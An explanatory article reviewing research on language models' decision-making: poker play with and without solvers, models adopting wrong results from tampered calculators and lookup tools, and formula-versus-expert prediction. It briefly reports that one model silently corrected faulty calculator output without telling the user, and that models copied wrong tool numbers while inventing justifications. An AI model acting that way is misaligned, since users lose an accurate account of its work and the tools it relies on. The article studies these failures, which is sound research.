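The model's choices on the contracts may have been consistent because the task was easy. The model wrote its estimate immediately before the decision, and the prompt told it to decline tasks it was not confident about. Because gains and losses were equal, accepting whenever success was more likely than failure was also the correct rule for a risk-neutral decider. The same rule failed in the stock-and-bond game, where the break-even probability was 0.8. Raising the penalty for a failed contract to $3 would test whether the model weighs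 the payoffs or only follows its confidence. The break-even probability would then be 0.75, so a model that still accepted at 60% would be ignoring the payoffs.

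## A poker model taught to call a solver

In poker, the break-even probability changes with every bet, so a player can't use a fixed cutoff. Programs called solvers can compute near-perfect play, which researchers can use to judge both a model's choices and its explanations. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) used solver play to study why language models play badly. They then trained a small model, ToolPoker, to call a solver.

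### Equity, pot odds and equilibrium

Suppose the pot holds 150 chips, including an opponent's latest bet, and a player must pay 50 to call, which means to match the bet and stay in. A hand's equity is the share of the pot it would win on average if nobody folded. If we ignore ties, this is its chance of winning. With equity e and no further betting, calling has an expected value of:

150e − 50(1 − e) = 200e − 50

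Folding is worth 0, so calling breaks even at a 25% chance of winning. This threshold comes from the pot odds, which compare the amount needed to call with the size of the pot. At 40% equity, "I am probably behind" is true and sounds like a reason to fold, but calling gains 30 chips on average.

Equity also depends on how often the opponent bluffs. Suppose it is the last round, the opponent has bet 50 into a pot of 100, and the player can beat only a bluff. The player should always call if more than 25% of such bets are bluffs and always fold if fewer are. At exactly 25%, both actions have the same expected value. The opponent's bluff risks 50 to win 100, so it breaks even when the player folds a third of the time.

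If the opponent bluffs with a quarter of these bets and the player calls two thirds of them, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Many poker solvers search for an equilibrium using counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). The program plays against itself many times and, at each decision, adds up how much more each action would have earned than its current strategy did. This total is the action's regret, and the program shifts towards actions where it is higher. Its average strategy gradually approaches an equilibrium.

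A solver may therefore return a mix, such as calling two thirds of the time, instead of a single best action. In a two-player game, someone who plays an equilibrium from both seats does not lose on average to anyone. But the solver computes its expected values for an opponent who also plays the equilibrium. The player in the example should always fold against someone who never bluffs.

### How models played without help

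Dai and colleagues first tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, including Qwen2.5-3B, GPT-4o and o4-mini. The models played Leduc Hold'em, which uses only six cards, and Limit Texas Hold'em, which uses a full deck and fixed bet sizes. In each game, every model played 100 hands against each of four programs, three trained by reinforcement learning and one based on CFR.

All eight models lost to the CFR-based program in both games, by 8 to 114 chips in Leduc and 57.5 to 323.5 in Limit. No strategy can beat an equilibrium on average, so the size of a loss is more informative than the fact that a model lost. A loss of 8 chips over 100 hands could be bad luck. Some models beat the other programs. In Leduc, GPT-4.1-mini won 41.5 and 60.5 chips from two of them, although these results are credited to GPT-4o in the paper's text.

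The researchers identified three faults in the models' reasoning: relying on rules of thumb, getting facts wrong, and acting against their own conclusions. One GPT-4o transcript shows the last two. The model held a king and a ten and could pay 1 chip to win a pot of 3, so it again needed 25% equity. It wrote that the hand was too weak to continue profitably, but an equity calculator gives the hand about 60%, which makes calling worth 1.4 chips on average if no more betting follows. GPT-4o then concluded that it should call, but answered "fold".

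Another example is less convincing. Dai and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-3B correctly reasoned that it should fold a ten and a three, then raised. But in the transcript they print, the model has a ten and a two, and its reasoning recommends raising. It calls the cards a "suited connector", which means neighbouring cards of the same suit, but these cards are neither neighbouring nor of the same suit. The reasoning is factually wrong, but the action follows from it.

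To measure the three faults, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini score 20 transcripts from each of five models. It gave 0 to 2 points each for reasoning from probability and game theory, factual accuracy, and consistency between the reasoning and the action. Every model scored highest on consistency, so by this measure the knowing-doing gap was the smallest of the three problems. In Leduc, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.53 for reasoning, 0.18 for accuracy and 1.53 for consistency, while o4-mini scored 1.80, 1.56 and 1.85.

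### Better prose and fewer chips

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B to play without a solver. They first used supervised fine-tuning on about 5,000 decisions in which a solver had chosen the action and GPT-5-mini had explained it in the style of a professional player.

Reinforcement learning followed, in one of two forms. In self-play, the model played against a copy of itself and received a reward based only on the result of the hand. In the solver-guided form, the reward for each action depended on how its regret compared with the average regret of the available actions. Another version of the model skipped the written examples and received only solver-guided rewards. The results in Leduc were:

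| Training | Average chips | Principles | Facts | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −47.9 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 |
| Solver-guided rewards only | −23.6 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.64 |
| Examples, then self-play | −72.6 | 1.89 | 0.88 | 1.66 |
| Examples, then solver-guided rewards | −9.8 | 1.93 | 1.06 | 1.86 |

After the examples and self-play, the model's reasoning scored twice as high for principles, but the model lost more chips. Its scores for facts and consistency hardly changed. Solver-guided rewards alone halved the losses and left the reasoning scores almost the same. This is unusually direct evidence that how expert a model sounds and how well it chooses can improve separately.

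The decline is larger than the difference between the averages. The untrained model did not play against itself, so its average covers seven opponents, while the other models' averages cover eight. Against the seven opponents they shared, the self-play model averaged −80.5 and did worse than the untrained model against every one.

The table does not show whether the examples or the self-play caused the extra losses. A reward based on the result of a hand is noisy because the result depends on luck as well as on the quality of the call. In Kuhn poker, a game with only three cards, the same training raised the average from −28.8 to +10.7.

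The score for principles is also a rough measure of verbal plausibility, since the judge checked for game theory and nobody asked readers whether the reasoning convinced them. Dai and colleagues had already used the three scores to select the training examples, so the model was in effect learning to write what the judge rewarded.

In one transcript, the best of these models held a queen, with a king face up on the table, and could fold, check or raise. It wrote that the equilibrium "prescribes calling here with probability 1.0", cited regret tables in support, and answered "call", although there was no bet to call and it had no solver to consult.

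*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a pilot experiment. A Qwen model fine-tuned on posts from a poker forum learned the vocabulary and some rules of thumb but did not reliably learn the logic behind good decisions.

### What ToolPoker does at each decision

ToolPoker, also built on Qwen2.5-7B, works as follows:

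1. The model reads the state of the game and starts to reason about it.
2. It writes a call to the solver, listing its cards, the public cards, the chips each player has bet, the number of raises and the legal actions.
3. A program runs the solver and an equity calculator and adds the results to the text. This tool return contains the recommended action, the probability of each action, the equity of the hand and the hands each player might hold.
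4. The model continues its reasoning with these figures and names an action.

Dai and colleagues put everything into one call because coordinating several tools gave the model more chances to make a mistake. They trained it in two stages, first on the 5,000 written examples with solver calls and returns inserted, and then by reinforcement learning on a set of 400,000 recorded game positions and solver actions. The reward was:

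reward = answer + a × format + b × tool use

The answer part is 1 if the model's action matches the solver's and −1 if it does not. The format part is 1 if the reasoning, call, return and answer appear in the required order, and 0 otherwise. The tool part is the share of calls that ran successfully. The terms a and b are weights. The reward does not depend on how many chips the model wins or how good its explanation is. In effect, it trains deference, which means following a calculated result even when the model's own verbal reasoning favors a different action.

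Rewarding a match with a single action causes a problem when the solver mixes actions. Suppose the solver bets 60% of the time and checks 40%, and the training data contain one action sampled from this mix. A model that always bets earns an average answer reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A model that samples independently from the same mix matches the recorded action 52% of the time and earns 0.04. The reward therefore favours predictable play, which an opponent can exploit.

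Other models have the same tendency without this training. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports that models given a set of probabilities to follow usually chose the more likely action. A tool that made the random draw largely solved this, but when models played the game themselves and their own prize rose, some did not use the tool. A designer could avoid the problem by having the program draw the action and return only the result.

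### What the solver changed

In Limit Hold'em, ToolPoker won between 60.5 and 63 chips from each of the three programs trained by reinforcement learning and lost 5.0 to the CFR-based one. It averaged +45.0, compared with −121.6 for the untrained model. In Leduc, it averaged +6.8 and lost 3.0 to the CFR-based program.

Dai and colleagues attribute the small losses to two kinds of error. Sometimes the model described the game incorrectly in its call, so the solver computed the answer to a different problem. At other times the solver returned the right action, but the model named another. This second error is a knowing-doing gap that remained after training meant to close it. Dai and colleagues do not report how often it occurred.

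The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Without the answer reward, the model lost 54.5 chips to the CFR-based program in Leduc, compared with 68.5 for the untrained model. Its reasoning still scored 1.89 for principles, but its consistency score fell from 1.91 to 1.45. Removing the format or tool reward changed the result against any opponent by at most 2.5 chips.

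Both stages of training contributed. When trained by reinforcement learning without the written examples, the model played worse and its reasoning was less principled. With only the examples, it gave explanations that sounded principled but were often factually wrong, and it played poorly.

Most of the chip results are imprecise. Dai and colleagues give no margins of error, and each pairing lasted only 100 hands. If a player typically wins or loses 3 chips on a Leduc hand, luck alone could easily move the total by about 30, so ToolPoker's +18.0 against one program and −3.0 against another may differ only by luck. They replayed each deal with the seats swapped, which removes some of the luck. The differences in Limit are larger, but a player there can win or lose up to 99 chips on a single hand. The overall improvement is more believable because ToolPoker did better than the untrained model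 against all four programs in both games.

### Explanations written around an answer

In Leduc, ToolPoker's reasoning scored 1.96 for principles, 1.95 for facts and 1.91 for consistency. GPT-5 gave the Limit transcripts nearly the same scores as GPT-4.1-mini did, so the results do not depend on one judge. But agreement between two models from the same company does not show that either would detect a bad explanation. To validate the judge, the researchers had it score 20 model transcripts that they had written with GPT-5's help, and it gave all of them full marks. This shows that the judge gives good explanations high scores, but it is little evidence of how the judge scores fluent but wrong ones.

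A training example in the paper contains errors of this kind. Each player's bets are 10 chips in its reasoning but 6 in its call to the solver. The answer is "call", although the legal actions are to raise, fold or check.

A program that only played the solver's action would need no language model and would break even against the solver on average. ToolPoker adds an explanation but writes much of it after the solver has returned its answer. This makes it easier to score well on facts, because the tool's output already contains the equity and the likely hands.

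When ToolPoker had only intermittent access to the solver, its factual accuracy fell first, while its scores for principles and consistency stayed fairly high. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had absorbed the main ideas of the strategy. The self-play results suggest that it may have absorbed the style instead. One way to find out would be to have the solver return a wrong action and see whether the model defends it, as researchers have done with calculators and lookup tools.

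Another test is whether an explanation helps its reader predict the right action in a new hand. Wang and colleagues turned solver output into short written rules and gave them to models in eight configurations, without showing them the solver's answer for the hand in question. The models' agreement with the solver's most frequent action rose from 57.2% to 76.1%. Good style alone could not have produced this gain. But the method used the solver's analysis of that hand to choose which rule to show, so the choice of rule may itself have been a hint.

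### Rules in place of a solver

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) gives more precise results for newer models without tools. Each model played 5,000 hands of no-limit Texas Hold'em, where players choose their own bet sizes, against a strong program, GTO Wizard AI. The scoring corrected for luck, which made the results about as precise as those from ten times as many hands without the correction. GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands. GPT-4o lost 65, about the same as a player who folds whenever possible. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16.

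Some mistakes came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 confused suited and unsuited cards in about 2% of its hands. In another example, Claude Opus 4.6 held a full house but described its cards as a king and a queen that had made nothing. A calculation based on that description would be useless even if the math were correct.

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) suggests that models also struggle to decide which principle to follow in a given hand. For example, the pot odds might favour calling while the opponent's pattern of bets favours folding. A model can explain both well and still give priority to the wrong one.

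In PokerSkill, an ordinary program reads the cards and the betting, classifies the situation and selects advice written for it by expert players. It also gives each hand a budget for how much betting the hand can support, and uses this to produce a short list of reasonable actions. The language model then chooses from the list. Against GTO Wizard AI, the losses in big blinds per 100 hands were:

| Player | Plain prompt | With PokerSkill |
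|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 8.7 |
| Rules without a language model | – | 13.2 |

The combination of GPT-5.5 and the rules did better than either alone. However, the version without a language model always took the first action on the list, which was not ordered by quality. A better way of choosing might have reduced its losses, so we cannot tell how much the language model's judgement contributed.

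Li and colleagues describe this as expert-level play, but all three models still lost. They base the description on a comparison with Slumbot, which won a 2018 computer poker competition and had lost 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands to the same opponent. PokerSkill and Slumbot did not play each other. PokerSkill uses no solver during play, but the experts who wrote its rules had learned from solver output.

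ToolPoker's solver recommends the action, while PokerSkill leaves the final choice to the model. PokerSkill's results suggest that verbal advice can improve a model's decisions when a program has first established the facts and removed the worst options.

The strongest recent models need less help from a solver in small games. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models against an equilibrium strategy in 27 computer-generated betting games. The five frontier models broke even without a solver, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. In a separate check of tournament decisions, GPT-6 Astra chose an action with the highest expected value 99.1% of the time, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the deal. This check covered few of the hardest games, most of which are too large to solve, so it does not show that Astra would play no-limit Hold'em equally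 well.

None of the models mixed its actions as the equilibrium does, but the researchers estimate that a perfect opponent could gain only about 0.02 chips per deal from this against Astra. Astra sometimes lost more by following the equilibrium. In a three-card game, it worked out how often to bluff and bluffed at that rate against Llama 3.3 70B, which called every time, so each bluff lost six chips.

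## Models given a wrong answer by a calculator or lookup tool

ToolPoker's training rewarded it for following the solver, which helps only if the solver is right. A model that readily follows tools may also accept a wrong number because a tool returned it. Researchers measure how often this happens by tampering with the tool so that it returns wrong answers.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave five models of the time a calculator that was sometimes broken. They wrote 300 short sums, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and showed the model each sum with the calculator's result. If the true answer was 25, a broken calculator might return 21 (one digit replaced), 205 (a digit inserted) or −25 (the sign reversed). The share of correct answers was:

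| Model | No calculator, best prompt | Correct calculator | Broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% |

The paper's text gives the largest fall as 47%, which matches the figure for Command-R, but its detailed results show that GPT-3.5 fell by almost 63 points. The models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it.

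Part of the fall comes from a change of prompt. The first column uses the prompt that worked best for each model, usually one with step-by-step reasoning and worked examples, while the last column uses a plainer one. When given reasoning and examples as well as the broken calculator, GPT-3.5 got 87% right, about the same as with no calculator, but Command-R got only 11%.

GPT-3.5 could also recognise many of the errors it copied. When Sun and colleagues asked it only to accept or reject the calculator's results, half of which were wrong, it judged 79% correctly, so it must have rejected at least 58% of the wrong ones.

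Whether a model rejected a result depended more on how many characters had changed than on how large the numerical error was. The character count is a poor guide when the result is used to make a decision. The firm choosing between supplier A, worth 950, and supplier B, worth 1,200, would still choose B if a calculator got one digit wrong and returned 1,100 for B. It would switch to A if the calculator dropped the first digit and returned 200.

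### When the model and the tool disagree

Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, asked seven models each question twice, once telling them to use only their own knowledge and once telling them to use only tools. The two answers disagreed, which the paper calls a tool-memory conflict, on 14.1% of questions for GPT-4o and 83.2% for the worst small model. The paper reports an average of 49.8%, but the figures in its table average about 40%.

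Mathematics had some of the highest conflict rates, often above 70% or 80% on arithmetic and algorithmic questions. Accuracy in mathematics was also 4.5 points lower when the two answers conflicted. "Memory" is a loose term here, since a model usually has to work out a sum rather than recall it.

Tool-based answers were right more often than the model's own answers for GPT-4o, but less often for QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Across all subjects, GPT-4o's tool-based answer was right and its own answer wrong on 7.2% of questions, and the reverse was true on 2.7%. For QwQ, the figures were 5.6% and 33.4%. Tools seldom fail that often by themselves, so QwQ may have called them incorrectly or misread the results. When GPT-4o had to settle a conflict in which one answer was right, whichever source it came from, it ended up wrong about 42% of the time, only slightly better than the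 50% expected from a coin toss.

Because these conflicts arose naturally, Cheng and colleagues could not decide in advance which source would be right. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) controlled whether the tool was right. It tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 542 factual questions with short answers, such as names and dates. Each model first gave its best guess without a tool. It then received the same question with a tool result that the researchers had made either correct or plausibly wrong.

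This gives four combinations. The results are for the four instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests:

| Model's own answer | Tool's answer | Best response | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Give the shared answer | No conflict to settle |
| Right | Wrong | Keep its own answer | Kept it in 6.5% to 17.1% of cases |
| Wrong | Right | Follow the tool | Followed it in 86.0% to 93.1% |
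| Wrong | Wrong | Reject both and report the conflict | Repeated the tool's answer in 78.4% to 86.0% |

Many earlier studies measured only whether a model used the tool's answer or its own, not whether it chose correctly. For example, two models could each face 100 conflicts, with the tool right in 50 and the model's own answer right in the other 50. One model follows the tool only when the tool is right, and the other only when the tool is wrong. Both follow the tool half the time, but the first gets every question right and the second gets every question wrong.

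The low retention rates are partly reasonable. The prompt required a best guess, so a model may have been unsure of some answers it got right, and an unsure model has good reason to accept what a lookup tool returns. The models' failure to mention the disagreement is harder to defend. Two annotators read 120 responses to wrong returns and found no mention of a conflict in any of them. The models may not have noticed the conflict, since they had given their own answers in a separate prompt. But in two of the four model families examined, the right answer was still prominent in the model's internal activations when it gave the wrong one.

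Increasing model size helped only a little. Llama 3.3 70B kept its right answer in 21% of cases when the tool was wrong and followed a correct tool in 96%, but it still repeated the tool's answer 85% of the time when both it and the tool were wrong.

Varlamov and colleagues left questions out of MemToC if their answers had to be computed from earlier answers. MemToC therefore uses factual questions, not expected-value calculations, and a model might treat a wrong multiplication result differently from a wrong date.

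### Training a model to resist the tool

Varlamov and colleagues also tried to train the four instruction-tuned models to choose the better source. They counted the training as a success only if a model kept more of its right answers without following correct tools less often. Supervised fine-tuning changed the results as follows:

| Model | Kept its own right answer | Followed a correct tool | Gave no answer after a tool error |
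|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% → 31.6% | 93.1% → 92.8% | 84.4% → 70.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2% → 26.9% | 86.3% → 91.8% | 99.5% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.5% → 3.3% | 91.8% → 97.7% | 80.6% → 77.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.9% → 53.4% | 86.0% → 57.9% | 73.9% → 16.2% |

Llama and Gemma met the standard. Qwen followed the tool more than before, whether the tool was right or wrong. Mistral kept far more of its right answers, but mostly because it had become less likely to follow any tool. It also began to answer in most cases where the tool returned only an error.

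Whether Mistral's training was worth it depends on how reliable the tool is. Suppose exactly one of the two answers is right, and q is the probability that it is the model's own. The chance of a correct final answer is then:

- original Mistral: 0.109q + 0.860(1 − q)
- fine-tuned Mistral: 0.534q + 0.579(1 − q)

The two versions are equally accurate when q is about 0.40. If the tool is right in nine out of ten such conflicts, the original would get 78% correct and the fine-tuned version 57%. The fine-tuned version would then make about twice as many errors, even though it looks better at resisting the tool's errors.

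Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, also succeeded on the same two models, but with smaller gains. Only the fine-tuned Gemma met the standard under all three wordings of the instructions.

Prompts involved a similar trade-off. Warning Llama that the tool might be unreliable raised retention by 13 points, but it also lowered the rate at which Llama followed a correct tool by 7 points and made Llama much more likely to answer after a tool error. Telling Llama that it could withhold an answer and report the disagreement cut that rate of following a correct tool from 88% to 24%.

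Models already commonly ignore correct tool results in mathematics. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined four models on four sets of problems. For every combination of model and problem set, at least 15% of the errors occurred because the model stuck to its own reasoning when the tool had returned the right answer. Making models more distrustful of tools in general would probably make these errors more common.

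### Wrong numbers in newer models

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 300 arithmetic problems. The models could run code, but the researchers changed every number the code returned. In the milder condition, they multiplied or divided each number by up to 2 and reversed the sign in half the problems.

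On average, the models answered with the altered number 35.5% of the time. When the error was larger, they still did so 24.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini solved 93.1% of the problems without a tool, but adopted the altered result on 49.1% of those. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so on only 7.1%, so not all newer models fail this way. The largest models in the study, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, took only the web-search test, where they adopted false answers about half the time.

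The models were much more likely to accept the same wrong number when it came from a tool call than when the user supplied it or it appeared as background text. Giving code output more weight is generally sensible because code usually calculates more reliably than people, but these models could have worked out most of the answers themselves.

Some reasoning transcripts contain doubts about the tool's result, and even the right value, but the model still gives the user the wrong one. This resembles the knowing-doing gap. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, therefore record separately whether a data-analysis agent checked a result and which value it finally used. They also cite a study of financial agents in which detecting manipulated data did not necessarily improve the recommendations.

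Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blindly Trust It* that when a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, received misleading search results, it was less likely to recover if its first step contained more hedging.

A pilot with 100 word problems also tested whether a bad tool is worse than none. Qwen2.5-7B scored 83% with a working calculator, 52% when the calculator returned nothing useful and 14% when its results were about 10% off. If a calculator were either accurate or faulty throughout each problem, it would have to be accurate on more than about 55% of problems to be worth using, assuming the model can't tell which problems are affected.

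### Accepting a result and checking it

A model can accept a tool's output or check it against something else, such as its own calculation. If a calculator returns 1,020 for 0.60 × 2,000, anyone can find the mistake by multiplying again. But if a database returns 0.60 as the supplier's delivery rate when the true rate is 0.40, finding the error requires delivery records or another source, because repeating the multiplication won't reveal it.

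In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave eight models school-level word problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result on 15% of calls. Wrong whole-number results were usually off by 1 or 2, or had two neighbouring digits swapped. Where the researchers could tell which value a model went on to use, Claude Opus 4.8 used the wrong one in 9% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 11% and Llama 3.1 70B in 63%.

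The models often corrected the calculator without comment. In one case the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Opus 4.8 continued with 6. Opus did this in 57% of the cases, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. This made its answer more accurate, but the user had no warning that the calculator was faulty.

These rates are mostly well below Yang and colleagues' average, probably in part because the tasks differed. Yang and colleagues included logarithms and powers, which are harder to check than word problems with small whole numbers. Adeniji and colleagues' calculator also had a separate 15% chance of error on each call, so repeating a call would usually return the right result.

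Adeniji and colleagues then gave five of the models chemistry questions that required looking up the energies of molecules. The models used a wrong retrieved value in 681 of 702 cases and almost never repeated the lookup. When the first retrieved value was wrong, their accuracy fell to between 2% and 4%. They had no independent way to check these values, so the results reflect their lack of information more than their judgement.

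The calculator results are more revealing, because the models could in principle redo the arithmetic. These five models used a wrong calculator result in 10.8% of cases in the word problems and 63.1% in the chemistry questions, where none of them ever redid a faulty calculation. The size of the increase is uncertain, because the chemistry questions had harder numbers, with energies such as −46.2465, and the errors differed in kind. But a model that catches errors in simple sums may not catch them in an expected-value calculation with awkward probabilities and large payoffs.

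### Warnings, reliability records and compulsory checks

Information about a tool's reliability could help a model decide when to check its output. In *Tools Fail*, warning GPT-3.5 that the calculator could be wrong and asking it to verify the output raised its accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step. Adding a confidence score for each result had mixed effects. With step-by-step reasoning alone, the score changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points in any model. When the prompt also included worked examples, the score raised Command-R's accuracy from 23% to 53%, but without reasoning or examples it lowered Gemini 1.5's from 90% to 76%. The researchers calculated the score by comparing each result with the true answer, so it was better information than a real calculator could provide.

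Yang and colleagues labelled search results as high or low reliability. The low label made every model they tested less likely to adopt false answers, but many still did. Instructions to verify results worked better. They reduced adoption of false answers for all three tools studied (search, code and a second language model that summarised documents) and largely preserved accuracy when the tools were right.

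A model may also fail to request a warning that is available to it. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave Qwen2.5 models a program that predicted the subject of a scientific paper. The models could also request a score designed to flag unreliable predictions. In 83% of cases, the 7-billion-parameter model made one call to get the prediction and never requested the score. Its answers matched the program's at least 97.6% of the time, compared with about 60% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The models had instructions to consult the tools, which explains why they made a call but not why they accepted the result.

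In one group of papers, the program was right 71% of the time. The same model was right 81% of the time when it had a different tool, which showed the subjects of papers linked by citations. Deferring to the program therefore reduced the model's accuracy, even though nobody had tampered with the program.

Models respond much more reliably to an explicit error message than to a plausible wrong value. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) inserted faults into multi-step tasks such as trading and booking travel. Six models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, but only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without an inserted fault, though some of these trials produced real errors. Reasoning models detected faults less often than conversational models from the same families.

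Telling models to check each result did not improve detection in Kraishan's experiment, although verification prompts had worked for Yang and colleagues. Kraishan tested the instruction on only one pair of models and measured whether they noticed the fault, while Yang and colleagues measured whether the wrong value reached the final answer. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can correct a value without mentioning it, as Opus did.

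A compulsory check had the clearest effect. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, gave two Claude models 31 mathematics problems and falsified at most one tool result in each. Accuracy on the affected problems was:

| Procedure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Compulsory review before the final answer | 100% | 100% |
| Optional review by a fresh copy of the model | 79.3% | 80.0% |
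| Optional check by a different calculation | 79.3% | 84.6% |

Both models had solved every problem when the tools worked. The optional checks helped little, mainly because the models seldom used them. They called the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 trials and the alternative calculation in 19 of 55. Nearly all the trials in which they used a check ended with the right answer. Under compulsory review, each model wrongly challenged a correct result in only one of 31 trials.

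The perfect scores may not carry over to harder problems, since the ones tested were easy enough to solve without a tool. The fault also affected only one call, so the model could get the right result by repeating the call, which it did in 11 of the 55 reviewed trials. A calculator with a lasting fault would have returned the same wrong answer again, so a check on an important figure should use a different method or source.

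## When a calculated expected value should decide

Even if a second calculation confirms that supplier B is worth 1,200 and supplier A only 950, the firm still has to decide whether to choose B when somebody has a persuasive argument for A. Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgement since the 1950s, and their results are a strong reason to follow the calculation. But in some well-known cases, a sensible person refuses to act on an expected value.

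### Formulas against experts

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts with statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as a student's success, and found that the formulas did better. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, looked for exceptions and found no study in which experts predicted better than a formula that used the same information.

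Most of these formulas are simple. They multiply each piece of information by a weight and add up the results. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past outcomes, but Dawes showed that much cruder weights also work. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one:

| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
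|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even random weights did better than the judges, as long as each piece of information counted in the right direction. Dawes attributes this to people being good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the recorded features did. Similarly, the models in Zheng's investment game estimated the probability of a good stock accurately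 but failed to combine it with the payoffs.

A later review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found a smaller advantage for formulas than Dawes's table suggests. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In many studies, formulas and experts were about equally accurate.

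Critics often replied that the studies had used the wrong experts, but Dawes points out that these critics never produced the right ones. In the study of psychosis and neurosis, only 5 of the 29 clinicians did better than equal weights, and none did better than the fitted formula. In another study, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They averaged about 74% correct, while predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were 80% correct.

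Another objection was that correlation doesn't account for some mistakes being worse than others. Dawes fairly answers that a university only has to rank its applicants. His other reply, that the critics never specified how bad each mistake would be in the case of the psychiatric patients, is less convincing. A hospital still needs a cutoff for treatment, and the right cutoff depends on how bad it is to treat a healthy person or miss a sick one. But this is a reason to add the value of each outcome to the formula, as an expected value does, rather than go back to intuition.

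The strongest objection to following a formula is that it may lack relevant information. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it. However, people make such exceptions too often. Dawes recalls a hospital that stopped using a formula for distinguishing psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although no clinician had ever done better than the formula. The clinicians made more errors, but theirs were less noticeable.

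### A coin game with an infinite expected value

Studies like these compare ways of combining the same information, so they don't show whether a calculation omits something important. The expected value calculation omits something important in the St. Petersburg game, where the player wins 2^k dollars if a fair coin first lands heads on toss k. The probability of that is 1/2^k, so each possible k adds 2^k × 1/2^k = 1 dollar to the expected value, which is therefore infinite.

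A risk-neutral player should therefore pay any price to play. Yet someone who paid $10,000 would get it back only if the first 13 tosses were all tails, which happens about once in 8,192 games. Almost everyone would refuse to pay that much, and they would seem to be trusting their intuition over the calculation.

But the calculation assumes a bank that can pay any prize. If the bank can pay at most 2^20 dollars, or about $1.05 million, the first 20 lengths still add $1 each. All longer games pay 2^20 dollars, and their combined probability is 1/2^20, so together they add only $1 more, for an expected value of $21. Doubling the bank's funds adds just one dollar, so even with a trillion-dollar bank the game is worth only about $41. The corrected calculation therefore also supports the person who refused to pay a fortune to play.

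That person may not have thought about the bank. They could have refused out of caution, since even a player who pays $21 has only a 1 in 16 chance of making a profit. Hayden and Platt argued in 2009 that people judge the game by its median result, which is only a few dollars. A good refusal can therefore be a sign that the calculation is missing an input, even if the person refused for a different reason.

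The same is true of language models. In June 2026, *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* reported how 28 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, priced the game. Most had extended reasoning switched off, and all had to answer with a single number. At the lower of two randomness settings, 25 models gave a finite price, and the median was $20. At the higher setting, 26 did, and the median was $10. The researchers had excluded several other models because they failed to calculate the expected value, so these low prices probably don't come from bad arithmetic.

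The researchers then ended the game after 20 tosses, with a prize of 2^20 dollars if all of them were tails. This makes the expected value $21, and most models now bid exactly that. Their bids tended to go up, although the shorter game never pays more than the original and so cannot be worth more. If a model had bid $10 on the original game because it doubted the bank could pay, it would have had to assume the bank held only $512. It seems likelier that the models had learned what a sensible answer to this famous puzzle looks like, although the study did not trace the source of the bids.

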